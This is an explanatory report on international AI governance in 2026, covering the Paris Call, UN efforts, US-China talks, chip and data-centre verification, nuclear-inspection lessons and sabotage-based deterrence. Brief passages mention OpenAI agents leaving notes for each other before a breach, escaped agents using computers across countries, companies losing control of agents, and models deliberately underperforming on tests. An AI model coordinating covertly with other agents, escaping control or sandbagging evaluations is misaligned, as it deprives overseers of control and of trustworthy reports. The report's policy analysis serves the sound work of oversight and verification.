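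The wording on incident alerts is even weaker. Signers "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline for reporting, whereas New York's law will give developers 72 hours. One useful idea is that reports should include warning signs as well as actual harm. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May, two months before the breach, might have counted as warning signs.

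Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. Signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would let countries without a testing institute learn from those that have one.

The declaration sets no common limit on risk, no timetable and no penalty, and it names nobody to check whether signers comply. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The published versions differ on whether verification is a priority. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the French presidency's website, and the Dutch version list it among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. None explains how verification would work.

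Supporters can reasonably see the Call as preparation for a stronger agreement, since countries have to agree on how to test models before agreeing on which results are acceptable. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so they would at least be present for the discussion.

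### The United Nations' one-year goal

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants a framework for managing AI risks that includes every country. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop one within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

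A day later he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said people trust because their makers have been held to account. He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on weapons that select and kill people without human control.

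The UN already has two bodies for AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, first met in Geneva in July. On its opening day the other body, an independent scientific panel, presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue hosts discussion, but neither can inspect a company or order it to do anything. The Security Council can impose duties on all states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

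allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will take over the work and its deadline, which is not binding on any government.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, are also negotiating directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the Chinese government's announcement, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications.

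In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding seems broader, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account, which does not define a major operation.

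The incident channel could help in a crisis like the one RAND simulated, where officials did not know who was behind a cyberattack. A prompt message from Beijing that a Chinese company had lost control of its AI agents might prevent retaliation against the Chinese state, but only if American officials believed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy advise in the title of their commentary, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), that the two capitals "need a habit of talking" beforehand.

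Neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That month he also had several executives sign an agreement, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad.

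*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes cybersecurity and crisis management as areas where the US and China could cooperate despite their mistrust. Both countries would suffer if criminals used AI to attack banks or hospitals, and neither has to slow its own developers to warn the other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

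### Which rules need agreement between states

A worldwide treaty is slow to negotiate, and many AI rules do not need one. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, gives four reasons for making a rule internationally. The harm may cross borders. Companies may move to countries with lax rules. Some countries may lack the money or expertise to manage a risk alone. Finally, companies may need compatible rules to avoid facing a different test in every market.

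Applied to particular risks, these reasons lead to quite different kinds of agreement.

| Matter | Main reason to cooperate | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives its customers dangerous advice | Weak, if the government can regulate the service | National law |
| Developers test models in different ways | Compatible rules | Shared technical standards |
| Small countries cannot test frontier models | Unequal capacity | Published results, training and access to computers |
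| Buyers look for DNA suppliers that do not screen | Lax jurisdictions | Similar laws in the main supplier countries |
| Escaped agents use computers in several countries | Harm across borders | An alert channel and agreed procedures |
| A developer publishes a model that is very good at hacking | Harm across borders and lax jurisdictions | A common rule on release, including China and the United States |
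| States want to limit the most dangerous training runs | Harm across borders and lax jurisdictions | An agreement that each side can verify |

The measures near the top of the table can start with a few willing countries. Common test formats among the Paris Call's signers would be useful even if China never adopted them. A rule on open-weight models would achieve much less without China, because people in every signing country could download a Chinese model.

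In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager reach a similar conclusion by classifying ways of governing a technology according to who enforces the rules. Companies and professions rely on their own norms, such as developers' safety frameworks, but these fail when someone gains more from breaking them than they lose in reputation. National standards add legal penalties and suit the deployment of AI, but governments may weaken them if they fear that stricter rules will drive business abroad.

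The three found a strong historical precedent for only one kind of international arrangement on powerful technologies with military uses. Countries that have the technology keep it from spreading and accept norms on how to use it, as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. An AI version would be harder to maintain, since stealing or publishing a model's weights is far easier than building a nuclear weapon. It would also favour the few countries that already have frontier developers, so other countries would want something in return.

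### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

States are unlikely to accept a burdensome limit unless they can check that their rivals obey it. For example, no treaty now requires independent safety tests before any training run above a certain size. If states agreed to one, inspectors would have to find the chips, learn what the chips were doing and confirm the test results.

Chips are a good starting point because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Each chip could be entered in a register when it leaves the factory, and its owner would report every sale. Such a register is technically simple, but nobody keeps a complete one, and many chips are already in use. Outsiders have only a rough idea of where chips are. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China the year before.

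A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. Someone could still cheat by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for this purpose. The method is therefore close to practical use, though less so against a government determined to tamper with the chips.

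Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Epoch AI already estimates the size of such sites from public permits and satellite images, which can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. This works now for the largest data centres, but a site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

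Images and electricity bills do not show what a data centre's computers are doing, so inspectors would have to go inside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists visits to data centres, chip factories and developers among ten possible methods. States have long inspected sensitive sites, but never AI data centres, where an inspector might steal commercial or military secrets. Governments would need to negotiate what inspectors may see and what equipment they may bring.

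### Checking a training run and sharing test results

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors might check how a model was trained. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the model weights it held in memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data and the program. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced them. They would then repeat small parts of that run to see whether they got the same weights.

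Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 registered chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if the 10,000 chips were never registered, the chance is zero however many registered chips the inspectors check. The method therefore depends on a nearly complete register.

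The developer's record would also show what the run was for. A large collection of malicious software in the training data, for instance, would suggest that the developer wanted a hacking model. The evidence will often be less clear, because much hacking ability comes from general training in code. In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways to check such records and caught a range of attempts to falsify them. Their results are encouraging, but the experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models and did not test deception that a state had spent years preparing.

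Newer training methods such as reinforcement learning make inspection harder, because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A country could describe a training run as ordinary use, and inspectors would need detailed records to tell the difference.

Sharing test results raises a different secrecy problem. A developer does not want to give a foreign government its model's weights, and the government may not want to reveal test questions about weapons or unpatched software flaws. Both could put their material into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. The enclave would run the test, release only the agreed result and produce a signed record of which program it used.

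OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in a small pilot, using an old, tiny model and harmless questions. Testing a frontier agent for days, with tools and several attempts, would be much harder. China might also distrust an enclave on an American chip. Running the test on a secure computer does not reveal whether the model is deliberately doing badly.

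Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and described six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Several imperfect layers can work well together. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and the chances were independent, at least one of the six would catch it 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶).

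They concluded that many of the technologies had not yet been built or tested against determined cheating. Methods that rely on people need no new inventions, but workers in authoritarian countries take a much greater risk by reporting a secret project. States could soon agree to monitor large data centres and exchange some test results, but they could not yet confidently verify compliance with detailed rules on what each training run may do.

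### What nuclear inspections suggest

Under the NPT, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar exchange might persuade countries without frontier developers to accept AI rules. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries would have a basic level of computing power.

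The treaty's worst failure resembles the problem of unregistered chips. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium in places it had not declared, including buildings at a complex the inspectors were visiting. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional agreement that gives it more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

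In 2023, Baker studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI development might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation includes inventing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system before a crisis so that governments can expand it quickly. AI chips are harder to track than plutonium because they are ordinary commercial products with millions of legitimate uses, but a secret group could not easily build its own factory for advanced chips.

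The NPT also shows that a treaty can be useful without including every country. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, yet far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. An AI agreement could work without countries that have few chips, but it could hardly work without the United States or China.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

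In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that does not depend on a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the idea that no major power could accept a rival building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

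A threatened state would therefore try to sabotage the project. It might start by spying, then secretly disrupt the training run, then openly attack the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the site. Since each side would expect this, neither would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the major powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspections.

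Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on its judgement of what a rival's research will soon achieve. If it waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that posed no danger.

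Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough to make that judgement. Computing power is an unreliable guide, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips. Oscar Delaney of IAPS said the argument depends on three claims: that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, that it is willing to sabotage the project, and that the United States would then back down. If each claim independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 34%.

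Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that a project on this scale is difficult to hide, because it needs enormous data centres and many employees, some of whom might leak information or be hacked. They also argued that a threat can deter without a precise red line, since nuclear powers have long left some of their intentions vague. They challenged critics to propose something better, given how hard a verified treaty would be to achieve.

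Their reply is persuasive about large projects, which satellites and spies can probably find. It is less convincing about timing, because seeing a data centre does not show how close the model inside is to gaining a dangerous ability. Even a successful cyberattack might delay the work by only a few weeks, and it might lead the other side to hide or fortify its next site.

The threat of sabotage might still give governments a reason to negotiate, since each would want proof that the other's data centres were not worth attacking. Agreed inspections could provide some of that proof. Without inspections, a false alarm would be especially dangerous, and the United States and China have not publicly said how they would use their new incident channel to handle one.
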